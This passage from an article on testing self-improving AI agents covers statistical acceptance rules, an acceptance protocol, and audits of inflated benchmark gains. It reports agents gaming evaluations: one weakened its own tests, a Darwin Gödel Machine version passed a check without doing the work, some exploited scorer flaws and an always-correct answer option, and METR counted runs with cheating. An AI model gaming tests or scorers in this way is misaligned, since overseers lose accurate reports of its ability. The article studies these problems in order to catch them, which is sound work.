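With an average effect of −1 point, the threshold in the example is 1 × 25 / 1 = 25 points. Testing on sixteen times as many tasks reduces the noise to 1.25 points and the threshold to about 1.6. The table shows the model's predictions for the two tests, with new tasks in every round.

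| | Noise of 5 points | Noise of 1.25 points |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 25 points | 1.6 points |
| Rounds with an accepted change, keep if better | 89% | 71% |
| Average true effect of those changes | −0.8 points | −0.2 points |
| Rounds with an accepted change, threshold rule | almost none | 20% |
| Average true effect of those changes | – | +0.3 points |

A threshold of 25 points makes the test useless in practice for these candidates. The improver should do more task runs or look for changes with larger effects. Even with the better test, keeping every apparent gain lowers performance on average.

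The threshold also depends on how far the work has progressed. In Hu and Tang's pilot runs on one task, the first rewrite of a crude instruction raised the score by an average of 5.6 points, which makes the threshold negative. Later rewrites lowered the score by an average of 9.4 points, with a spread of 7.1. At a noise variance of 0.15 per task, which is within the range they measured, the threshold for these later rewrites is about 17 points with 16 test tasks and about 1 point with 256.

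This rule is optimal only for a single decision, because it doesn't account for how a change affects later rounds. It also requires knowing μ and s, which an improver can learn only by measuring many candidates accurately.

### The rules in use

| Rule | When it keeps the best candidate | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep if better | Its measured gain is above zero | Nothing further |
| Significance test | Its gain would be unlikely by luck, usually below 5% | A number of tasks fixed in advance |
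| Choose, then confirm | It wins on one half of the tasks and beats the incumbent on the other half | Enough tasks to split |
| Bayes rule | Its estimated true effect is positive | A pilot to estimate μ and s |
| Anytime-valid test | The evidence reaches a set level at any point during testing | Tasks that arrive one at a time |

The threshold in a 5% significance test doesn't depend on how harmful the typical change is. It is about 1.64 times the noise, which is 8.2 points in the first column of the earlier table and 2.1 in the second. For the candidates in that table, 8.2 points is far too lenient and 2.1 is slightly too strict.

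An ordinary significance test is also valid only if the improver checks the results once. If it checks after every task and stops at the first significant result, it has many chances to mistake luck for improvement. Anytime-valid tests, such as ZayxShawn's PACE, avoid this problem. PACE ignores tasks on which both versions get the same result and treats the rest as a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. The stake grows by half when the candidate passes a task that the incumbent fails, and shrinks by half when the reverse happens. PACE accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 20.

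If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets are at best fair, so the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the improver checks. Eight wins at the start are enough to reach 20, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6, but after one early loss the candidate needs ten wins. The order of the tasks matters because the test stops once the stake reaches 20. A candidate with eight wins and four losses would pass only if all the wins came first.

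PACE limits the risk of a false acceptance for each candidate but not for the whole run. At 5% each, a hundred worthless candidates could produce five false acceptances on average. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent that works from a fixed error budget instead. Every modification has to pass an anytime-valid test, and the system records each decision and how much of the budget it used in an auditable certificate.

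The test builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine, a 2025 system by Wu and colleagues that limits the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run. It divides this error budget among the decisions, giving later ones smaller shares. One simple schedule gives the kth decision a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), and these shares never add up to more than 1. With a total error budget of 5%, PACE's bets would have to reach 40 for the first candidate and 2,200 for the tenth. The tenth would need 19 wins in a row, so strict control over a long run rules out all but very large improvements.

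*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* offers little evidence on how well such a gate works. In single runs on 52 SWE-bench problems, two strong models solved 4 and 5 more problems with all the system's active mechanisms than without them, but these runs did not include the gate for harness changes because it took too long. The paper also calls it an open conjecture whether the published guarantees it combines still hold when an agent generates its own data and tests.

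### When the guarantees stop applying

Testing the best of several candidates breaks the guarantee of a significance test or PACE, because both require the improver to choose the candidate before seeing its results. If four candidates are no better than the incumbent and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is up to 18.5%. The improver can fix this by dividing the 5% threshold by four, or by choosing a candidate on one set of tasks and testing it on another.

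Reusing tasks in later rounds causes a different problem, because a lucky incumbent keeps its inflated score and later candidates have to beat it. If that score is 13 points too high, a candidate that is truly 5 points better will appear 8 points worse, unless it is also lucky on those tasks. The comparison can also be biased toward the candidate if the proposer reads failures from the test tasks and writes edits to fit them. Choosing a candidate on one half of the tasks and confirming it on the other doesn't help for long, because after the first acceptance both halves have influenced the choice of incumbent.

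The Bayes threshold assumes new tasks in every round too. Hu and Tang call the effect of an overrated incumbent "lock-in". Lock-in blocks good changes, but it may partly replace the missing threshold by blocking harmful ones as well.

### Hu and Tang's experiments

Hu and Tang tested these rules on small Qwen models that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model saw four of its failures and wrote four new instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school math problems (GSM8K).

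In one set of runs, every candidate was also scored on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, including 75% to 100% of the time on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace, and rewrites lowered the score by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points. Stronger proposers did little better. With 16 test tasks, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead over the other candidates was real, depending on the model and the task.

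A larger study followed, with eight runs per condition and hypotheses fixed beforehand in a dated plan. Some loops kept every change that appeared to help. By the end, their selection scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their held-out accuracy when they used 16 selection tasks, and 1 to 5 points higher when they used 256. The table shows how much the agents gained on held-out items.

| Model and task | Keep if better, 16 tasks | Significance test, 16 | Choose, then confirm, 16 | Bayes rule, 16 | Keep if better, 256 |
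|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 | 3.1 |

None of the stricter rules reliably beat keep-if-better. Over all 32 pairs of runs with 16 tasks, the Bayes rule ended 2.1 points below keep-if-better (standard error 1.1), and choose-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below it (standard error 1.2). The significance test missed most of the available gain on TREC because it almost never accepted a change. Using sixteen times as many tasks helped more than any rule did on TREC, but did not measurably help on the other two.

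The stricter rules did help when Hu and Tang tested them on single decisions with new tasks. With 16 tasks, the average keep-if-better decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the Bayes rule raised it by 0.28. The Bayes rule did better mainly because it accepted changes less often, in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. Nearly 60% of the changes accepted under either rule were harmful.

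Lock-in is a plausible reason this advantage disappeared over whole runs. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 tasks, the model predicts an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1, although predictions for individual settings were off by several points. For changes accepted against an already selected incumbent, it predicts 9.7 points, but the observed average was 5.2. In the earlier runs, the share of candidates that appeared to beat the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in the last ten rounds, so keep-if-better had unintentionally become a strict rule.

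A small exploratory test also supports this. Hu and Tang ran keep-if-better with 64 new tasks in every round, so the incumbent no longer benefited from an earlier lucky score. The agents accepted twice as many changes but gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The result is only suggestive, because there were three runs of each kind and the proposer's examples also came from the selection tasks.

Small test sets also overstate progress when the starting version is already good. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, began with a competent instruction, the average measured gains in loops with 16 tasks were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 tasks, the measured gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. These averages include four runs per condition that Hu and Tang added after seeing the first four.

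Using more validation tasks doesn't always improve the final agent, because it leaves less of the budget for the search. Hu and Tang also ran GEPA, the prompt optimizer mentioned earlier. After 1,000 task runs on TREC, its true gain was about 19 points with either 16 or 256 validation tasks, but the reported gain with 16 was 38.8 points. The smaller set left room for about ten times as many attempts at a better prompt, which may have made up for worse choices among them.

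### Why PACE seemed to do better

ZayxShawn reached a more favorable conclusion about strict acceptance, using even smaller Qwen models and 40 selection tasks. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. PACE accepted only that removal. Keep-if-better accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not improve results on a separate set of 120 tasks.

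In a second experiment, the models' answers varied randomly and no large gain was available. Keep-if-better accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement. The smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost no changes and stayed at the starting score.

The two studies differ more on how much unnecessary changes matter than on final accuracy. In ZayxShawn's first experiment, both rules gained 57 points with the 1.5B model. With the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points and keep-if-better gained 54, but keep-if-better's result varied by 30 points between runs, so five runs are too few to establish that the difference is real. When the planted fault was milder, keep-if-better gained slightly more, 18 points against 14. PACE's clear advantage was making far fewer unnecessary changes, and in the first experiment it also used about 18% fewer tests.

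The available improvements also differed. Fixing a planted fault worth 50 points produces eight wins almost immediately, and when no real gain exists, the best policy is to reject every change. Hu and Tang's TREC agents had many smaller gains to find. If two versions differ on 30% of tasks, a 16-task test gives only about five informative results, so PACE can't accept a change even if it wins all of them.

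Randomness in the agent's answers may explain why keep-if-better accepted so many more changes in ZayxShawn's second experiment. Hu and Tang's models gave the most likely answer each time, and the program stored the result, so an incumbent that scored well by luck kept that score. If an agent's answers vary and the improver retests the incumbent each round, a lucky score tends to fall, and the next candidate has a lower score to beat. Neither study isolated this effect.

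In Hu and Tang's early runs, agents on Banking77 ended 5.4 points below where they started, a loss like the one ZayxShawn reported. In their larger study, the loss shrank to 0.6 points, well within the noise. They tested the published version of PACE only on single decisions, not over whole runs. It gained 0.02 points with 16 tasks and 0.43 with 128, while keep-if-better lost 0.47 points with 16 tasks and gained 0.50 with 128.

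A strict rule therefore seems most useful when the current version is already good, changes are hard to undo, or an unstable agent causes problems for its users. Keep-if-better is reasonable early on, when the starting version is crude and many changes help. Both studies used short instructions and tasks with simple answers, so neither shows how the rules compare when an agent edits its tools or control code.

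### An agent that is free to grow

The rules so far apply to one change at a time. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines whether test results stay reliable as an agent keeps enlarging the set of versions it could become. The answer depends on the set's *capacity*, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of yes-or-no tasks for which versions in the set can produce every possible pattern of answers. If the set includes a version to match any pattern of answers on 100 tasks, a perfect score on those tasks doesn't show how a version will do on the next one.

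They ask for a *distribution-free* guarantee, which has to hold whatever kind of tasks the agent meets, as long as training, test and future tasks are independent draws from the same source. Let G be the family of all versions that the agent could reach under its own rules for changing itself. They prove that such a guarantee exists if and only if:

capacity of G ≤ K, for some finite K

If the capacity is bounded, a standard theorem gives the number of tasks needed for measured and true error rates to agree closely for every version in G at once. If the capacity is unbounded, then for any number of tasks, there is a set of that size that some version in G matches perfectly while failing elsewhere, so no fixed number of tasks is enough for every possible source.

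The limit on flexibility has to apply to all the versions an agent could produce, taken together. For example, an agent might answer from a stored list and rewrite the list after every test. Each list has no flexibility by itself, but if there is no limit on length, the lists together can match any set of answers.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose two conditions for accepting a change. The new version must stay inside a family whose capacity is limited in advance, and its error rate on the validation tasks must be at least 2ε + τ lower than the old version's. ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any version in the family, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. The margin includes ε twice because the measured errors of the old and new versions could each be off by that much. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least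 τ.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, this rule lets the improver reuse the validation tasks any number of times, because the margin already covers every version it could try. But the family of versions and the thresholds must be fixed before anyone sees the validation results. The agent also must not be able to loosen the rule, since that would be an easy way to get more changes accepted.

A standard bound requires ln(2N/0.05) / (2ε²) tasks to keep the measured scores of N versions all within ε of their true values with 95% probability. If ε is 5 percentage points, a list of 1,000 versions written in advance needs about 2,100 tasks. The memory that Yang and colleagues limited to 12 entries of 400 characters could hold so many different texts that the same guarantee for all of them would need about 5.3 million tasks.

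Any real agent has finite storage, so its capacity is bounded, but the bound can be far too large for the available tests to guarantee good performance on new tasks. A growing agent may still do well, as large neural networks often do on new data despite their enormous capacity, because real tasks are much more regular than the worst case. But an agent that can add memory, code and network layers without limit can't rely on a good validation score alone. It also needs new test tasks from time to time, and capping its growth keeps the old ones useful for longer.

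### A protocol for accepting changes

No study has tested the following steps together. They combine the parts that have some support.

1. **Separate the tasks.** Give the proposer one group to read, use a second for selection, keep a supply of unused tasks for checks after each acceptance, and lock away a final held-out set. Store the tests, the acceptance rule and the size limits where the agent can't edit them.
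2. **Measure the proposals.** Score about 20 early candidates on as many tasks as the budget allows, and estimate their average effect and spread. Calculate the threshold, treating the first changes to a crude agent separately from later ones. If no plausible gain could pass, buy more tests, using the sample-size formula given earlier, or try a different kind of change.
3. **Compare on equal terms.** Run the incumbent and all the candidates on the same tasks in the same round. If every candidate wins, retest the incumbent before accepting any of them.
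4. **Match the rule to the risk.** Early in the work, keep the best candidate if it scores higher. Once the agent is good, require the gain to exceed the threshold. For a change that would be hard to undo, choose the candidate on the selection tasks and then run PACE on unused ones.
5. **Save everything before switching.** The saved copy should include the prompts, tools, memory, control code, weights and improver settings. Restoring only the edited file may not be enough, because the agent may since have written memories or code that depend on it.
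6. **Measure again after each acceptance.** Run the old and new versions on unused tasks, and record this result in place of the score that won the selection. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 selection tasks, checking the final version against the original on 64 unused items removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. At the $2 per task run that Robeyns and colleagues paid, such a check costs $256. Because it also removes the accidental protection of an inflated score, combine it with the threshold from step 2.
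7. **Set the rollback rule in advance.** For a good incumbent, return to the saved version if the new one does worse on the unused tasks. For a crude one, a clear loss, such as 10 points on 64 tasks, is a better trigger, because smaller losses are often noise. Move the used tasks to the selection set afterward, since they have now influenced a decision.
8. **Look for slow decline.** After every five acceptances, compare the current version with the original and with the last version that passed this check, on a few hundred unused tasks if possible. Five changes that each lose 1 point will probably pass the smaller checks, but together they lose 5 points. If the current version has fallen behind, restore the better one and raise the threshold before continuing.

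## Checking what a reported gain consists of

A gain can pass every step of the acceptance protocol even if the agent is no better at its work. Retesting on unused tasks removes luck, including the winner's curse, but a repeatable gain can still have several causes. The agent may have adapted to these particular tasks, it may now make five attempts where it used to make one, or it may have learned what the scorer accepts without learning to do the work.

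| Source of the gain | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| General improvement | A warning when an edit has changed no file | The gain holds on new tasks from another source, with equal computation and sound scoring |
| Fitting the test tasks | A note of the software version that one task needs | Test on unseen tasks |
| More computation per task | Five attempts and a vote | Give the original agent the same computation |
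| Exploiting the scoring | Always picking an answer option that happens to be right every time | Repair the scoring or disable the trick, then test again |

### The original agent on the same budget

An improvement run attempts the same tasks many times, so some of its gain may come from the extra attempts alone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared four ways to spend five attempts per task:

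- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- Sequential refinement makes the attempts in order, and each begins with a summary of the one before.
- Harness evolution, using the method of Lin and colleagues, tries five successive versions of one harness that all the tasks share.
- Harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task after every attempt.

The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 command-line tasks. In one experiment, the agent had to judge its own work, while in the other, each method could see the results of the tests that grade the task. The table gives averages over three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two runs each.

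| Method | Without test results | With test results: solved in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

If these scores are as noisy as those Zeng and colleagues measured on the same benchmark, the difference between two averages in the first column has a standard error of about 2 points. Parallel sampling's lead over harness evolution is therefore probably real, but harness scaling and parallel sampling are too close to tell which is better. Doubling the budget to ten attempts with Opus 4.6 also gave harness evolution no advantage.

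This comparison is a little unfair to harness evolution because it counts the whole improvement run against these 89 tasks. A better harness should also help on thousands of new tasks without another run, whereas extra attempts have to be repeated on every task. A reusable harness should therefore be tested on new tasks. Wang and colleagues did this too, using 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final measurement. The average score was 63.2% both before and after harness evolution. With so few tasks, the standard error is about 3 points, so the experiment could have missed a true gain of 4 or 5 points.

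Lin and colleagues reported a rise from 69.7% to 77.0% with GPT-5.4 on the earlier version of the benchmark. In Wang and colleagues' newer experiments, which used the corrected version, the same starting harness and model scored 75% to 76% before any revision. The corrected version repairs 28 of the 89 tasks, which probably explains part of the difference, although the settings may have differed too. If the repairs explain all of it, they raised the score by nearly as much as ten rounds of harness editing did. Wang and colleagues also switched off a component of the method that looks up harnesses other people have already tuned to the benchmark.

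They then read the edits and found that, under harness scaling, most recorded a particular fix instead of a general strategy. One was an instruction to install version 8.16.1 of the Coq proof assistant, and another put facts about a specific dataset into the prompt. Such notes save time on tasks the agent could already solve, but they rarely turn a failure into a success. Memorizing is natural in a harness that serves one task, so this finding applies less to harness evolution, where the edits were more general, such as instructions to produce output early or to copy fragile files before changing them. These more general edits produced no measurable gain on the 34 test tasks, although the advice sounds sensible.

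### Splitting a gain into parts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, estimate how much each cause contributes. They build two extra versions of the agent. One keeps the original harness but gets as much computation per task as the revised harness uses, for example through repeated attempts and a majority vote. The other keeps the revised harness but switches off any mechanism that relies on a quirk of the benchmark. If S is the score on the selection set, then:

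computation = S(original with more computation) − S(original)

fitting = S(revised) − S(revised without the quirks)

remainder = S(revised without the quirks) − S(original with more computation)

The three parts add up to the total gain. "Fitting" here covers both adapting to the tasks and exploiting the scoring. An AI agent looks for the quirks and proposes the two versions, and a person reviews its choices.

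With the small model Qwen3-4B, the revised harness solved 13 more of the 48 selection tasks from SWE-bench Verified than the original did, a gain of 27.1 percentage points. One of its new rules warned the agent if a repair added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more, because successful repairs in this set tended to be short. Without that rule, the agent solved three fewer tasks. The revised harness also made 44% more model calls than the original, and the original solved three more tasks when given three attempts instead of two. The remaining seven tasks in the gain come from mechanisms such as telling the agent when an edit has had no effect.

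The remainder is only an upper bound on general improvement, because it still includes luck and any quirks that the analysis can't find or can't disable separately. Ding and colleagues first check that the total gain is statistically significant, but on the same tasks used to select the revised harness. With Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-Coder-30B on SWE-bench Verified, the remainder was the entire gain (8.3 and 12.5 points, respectively), yet both revised harnesses did worse than the originals on 50 held-out tasks.

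The estimate can also be too low. If one mechanism both exploits a quirk and uses most of the extra computation, the method may subtract the same gain twice. Disabling a quirk could also break something useful that depends on it.

Ding and colleagues analyzed 25 combinations of model, benchmark and improvement method. In the 21 with a significant gain, fitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and computation for 14%, which leaves 32%. Averaging their individual results by benchmark gives very different pictures:

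| Benchmark | Combinations | Fitting | Computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMathematicianBench (multiple-choice questions on research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (producing many varied answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks. ALFWorld and LiveMathematicianBench supply 13 of the 21 combinations, and weighting every benchmark equally would lower the average share for fitting to 44%.

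The ALFWorld results also show that held-out tasks can fail to reveal when an agent has been fitted to a benchmark. For the smallest model, the improver produced a 503-line program that lists the likely locations of 47 kinds of object, recognizes the wording of each type of chore, and never calls the language model. The program solved every selection task and 93.3% of the held-out ones, because both sets come from the same simulator. It would suit someone who only needs to solve ALFWorld, since it costs almost nothing to run, but its score isn't evidence of an agent that plans better.

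LiveMathematicianBench has a flaw that lets agents identify some correct answers from their wording. Some questions include an option saying that another answer is correct "but a stronger result can be proven." This option appeared in 21 of the 35 selection questions and was correct every time. All three improvement methods that Ding and colleagues tested discovered the pattern. It also holds in the held-out questions, so one agent correctly answered all 53 that included this option but only 22 of the 71 that didn't.

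The usual way to guard against fitting is to choose the final version with separate validation tasks. Doing this raised the held-out score in 10 of 16 combinations and lowered it in the other 6. This check can't detect fitting to a pattern that the validation tasks share with the selection tasks.

### One sentence and a repaired scorer

Zeng and colleagues took the largest reported gains, on twelve benchmarks, and tested them with three models. For each gain, they read the revised prompts and skills, picked the one instruction that seemed most responsible, and added only that instruction to the original agent. Across the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, the single instruction recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

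They then fixed the scoring flaws they had found and scored the same agents again. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The table gives some of the scores behind these figures.

| Benchmark and model | Original agent | Revised agent | Original plus one rule | Original, repaired scoring | Revised, repaired scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.4 nano | 33.5 | 64.6 | 62.5 | 58.0 | 64.7 |
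| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPT-5.6 Luna | 11.5 | 51.0 | 69.3 | 80.3 | 82.8 |
| DocVQA (questions about document images), GPT-5.4 nano | 61.0 | 82.0 | 79.9 | 88.3 | 88.1 |
| LiveMathematicianBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.9 | 68.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles), GPT-5.4 nano | 40.2 | 63.6 | 58.4 | 77.0 | 82.8 |

On SpreadsheetBench, the released grader did not calculate formulas, so it treated every cell containing one as empty. The rule was to write the computed value instead. On AIME, the grader accepted only a bare whole number. GPT-5.6 Luna could already do most of the mathematics, and it learned to submit its answers in that form. For LiveMathematicianBench, the repaired scores cover only the questions without the option that is always right.

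Learning an answer format is sometimes useful, for example when a company's software accepts only bare numbers. But the gain is limited to that format, and one line of instructions would have achieved most of it without an improvement run.

The audit has limits. Zeng and colleagues wrote each rule after reading the revised instructions, so the test shows that one rule can be enough but doesn't show that the rest of the instructions are useless. For some benchmarks, the repaired scoring used two language models to judge whether an answer meant the same as the reference, and both were among the three models being tested. A repair can also introduce a new scoring quirk. The remaining gains of about 6 points on SpreadsheetBench came partly from avoiding functions that the replacement spreadsheet program couldn't calculate.

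Zeng and colleagues repeated some improvement runs using the repaired scoring from the start, to see whether better scoring would lead to different improvements. On OfficeQA and SpreadsheetBench, methods that edit prompts and skills gained 5.8 points in one case and at most 1.9 points in the others.

Repairing the scorer doesn't help if the questions no longer require the skill being tested. SearchQA is meant to test whether a model can answer from search results, but removing all the results changed the three models' scores by only −2.3 to +0.9 points, because the models already knew most of the answers.

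Faulty benchmarks can also mislead an agent while it is improving, because it may treat a broken test as its own mistake and learn the wrong lesson. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026) audited 74 tasks that agents frequently failed on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. The audit found a fault in the benchmark for all 74 tasks, and confirmed a fault in the agent for only 35. Hu chose these tasks for their failures, so they are not typical of the benchmark, but failures are what a self-improving agent studies.

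Researchers can test whether a gain comes from stored experience by altering that experience. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes such a test for four agents that learn through memory while their weights stay fixed. If an agent does just as well when the lessons in its memory are corrupted, the content of those lessons can't explain its improvement.

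### When the system runs its own evaluation

In the cases so far, people wrote the tasks and the scoring, and the agent found weaknesses in them. A self-improving system may also produce its own evaluation, and Sengupta points out that most theoretical guarantees about learning don't cover this situation.

An agent that writes its own tests may test only the cases it already handles. In one of the Terminal-Bench runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent weakened its tests after they revealed unexpected behavior, and the improver had to add a rule against this. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests although the robot never completed the task.

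An agent that judges its own results may reward its own mistakes. Suppose it answers half of all questions correctly, and its judge accepts every correct answer and 20% of the wrong ones. The measured score is 60%. If revisions make the wrong answers more persuasive, so that the judge accepts half of them, the score rises to 75%, although the agent still answers only half the questions correctly. Testing on new questions won't reveal the problem, because the same judge will accept the same kind of wrong answer. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden check stayed the same.

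A reported gain needs to be checked on tasks that played no part in development, using a grader that does not share the errors of the judge that guided development. Using a different model as the grader helps only if it makes different mistakes, so it is worth having people check a sample of its decisions or, where possible, comparing them with known answers.

An agent with access to the scorer's files could change the score directly. The obvious defense is to run the scorer on a separate machine or account where the agent has no write access, and to keep the answers out of its reach. An agent can also cheat without touching the scorer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine satisfy a check without doing what the check measured.

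Evaluators then have to decide how to count runs in which the agent cheated, and their choice can affect the result more than any improvement to the agent. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs with cheating. The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest for the same model, and METR did not regard these figures as robust. If a developer tested an old agent under a strict rule and a new one under a lenient rule, the change of rule alone could look like a large improvement.

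### Gains that held up

Some gains survive these checks. On HotpotQA, GEPA's prompts kept gains of 5.5 to 7.6 points after Zeng and colleagues repaired the scoring. In repeated improvement runs, the benefit came from better searching, as the agent found about 10 percentage points more of the articles it needed. On HoVer, a benchmark that requires finding several articles to check a claim, the auditors found no flaw in the scoring, and gains of 8 to 13 points came from better search strategies.

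Ding and colleagues' bug-fixing results are also partly encouraging. One model gained 33.3 points on the selection tasks, of which 94% was remainder, and its revised harness also did better on held-out tasks. The main change made the harness detect when it had failed to parse the agent's output, a problem that could occur in any repository. Tian and colleagues' travel-planning agents also improved on held-out tasks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's final agent kept a large advantage when run with a model that its search had not used.

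The largest gains at a matched budget come from games. Wang and colleagues compared a fixed harness with one that the agent could revise while playing the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Both had up to 2,000 moves per game. Letting the agent revise its harness raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. With Claude Opus 4.8, the revisable harness did better on 19 games and worse on 4.

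In one game, for example, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the shapes on the screen. With a harness that could revise only its memory, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 moves. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared the shapes pixel by pixel, and it finished all six levels in 256 moves.

Each of these harnesses adapted to a single game, so the experiment doesn't show that a harness from one game would help in another. The budget counted moves but not thinking or tool use, and with Opus 4.8 the agent ran its own tools about 132 times per game, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. A second set of five games used a 12-hour limit instead, which matches computation more strictly. The average gains in that set were smaller, at 6.4 points for Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.

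In most of these cases, we can identify what the agent could not do before and what the change added. Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench offers fewer opportunities for such gains, because a shell and a short prompt are already enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve.

### What published studies test

Different claims of self-improvement need different evidence. The table adapts the requirements that Chen and colleagues set out.

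| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The final agent is better | A gain on held-out tasks with an independent grader and equal computation | A gain on the selection set |
| Gains build up over rounds | Scores for every kept version on the same separate tasks | A test of the final version only |
| The method works reliably | Two or more complete improvement runs, each with a separate test | Repeated tests of one final agent |
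| The improver itself got better | Old and new improvers that start from the same agent with the same budget | A better final agent |
| Improvement is speeding up | Several such comparisons, with growing differences | A few successful rounds |

Chen and colleagues checked 114 studies against these requirements, including 90 that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 60% tested the result on tasks not used in selection, and 22% tested two or more complete runs. The rates were lower, 45% and 14%, in a random sample that a person coded independently. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some relevant comparison, but only four started the old and new improvers from the same point with the same budget. Claims that lack these tests may still be true, but readers can't tell whether they are.

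### A checklist for reading a claim

1. Identify the claim in the table above, and look for the evidence in the same row.
2. Find out which tasks produced the headline number. If their scores influenced any choice during development, treat the number as a selection score. If they share a template, simulator or answer pattern with the selection tasks, look for a result on a different benchmark too.
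3. Compare the tokens or model calls per task before and after. If they rose, look for a comparison with the original agent on the larger budget. Simple repeated attempts are the minimum.
4. Read the revised harness if it is public. Look for fixed answers, names of particular tasks, lookup tables and formatting rules. Add the most suspicious instruction to the original agent by itself and see how much of the gain returns.
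5. Read about 20 of the original agent's failures. If many contain correct answers that the scorer rejected, repair the scorer before measuring anything else. Then read about 20 of the new successes to see whether the agent did the work.
6. Ask who wrote the tests, who judged the answers, and whether the agent could change either. If any runs involved cheating, ask for the result with those runs counted as failures.
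7. Count complete improvement runs separately from repeated tests of one final agent, and compare the gain with the variation between runs.
8. Ask what the agent can do now that it couldn't do before. If nobody can name it, look for the gain with another model and on tasks from another source before relying on it.
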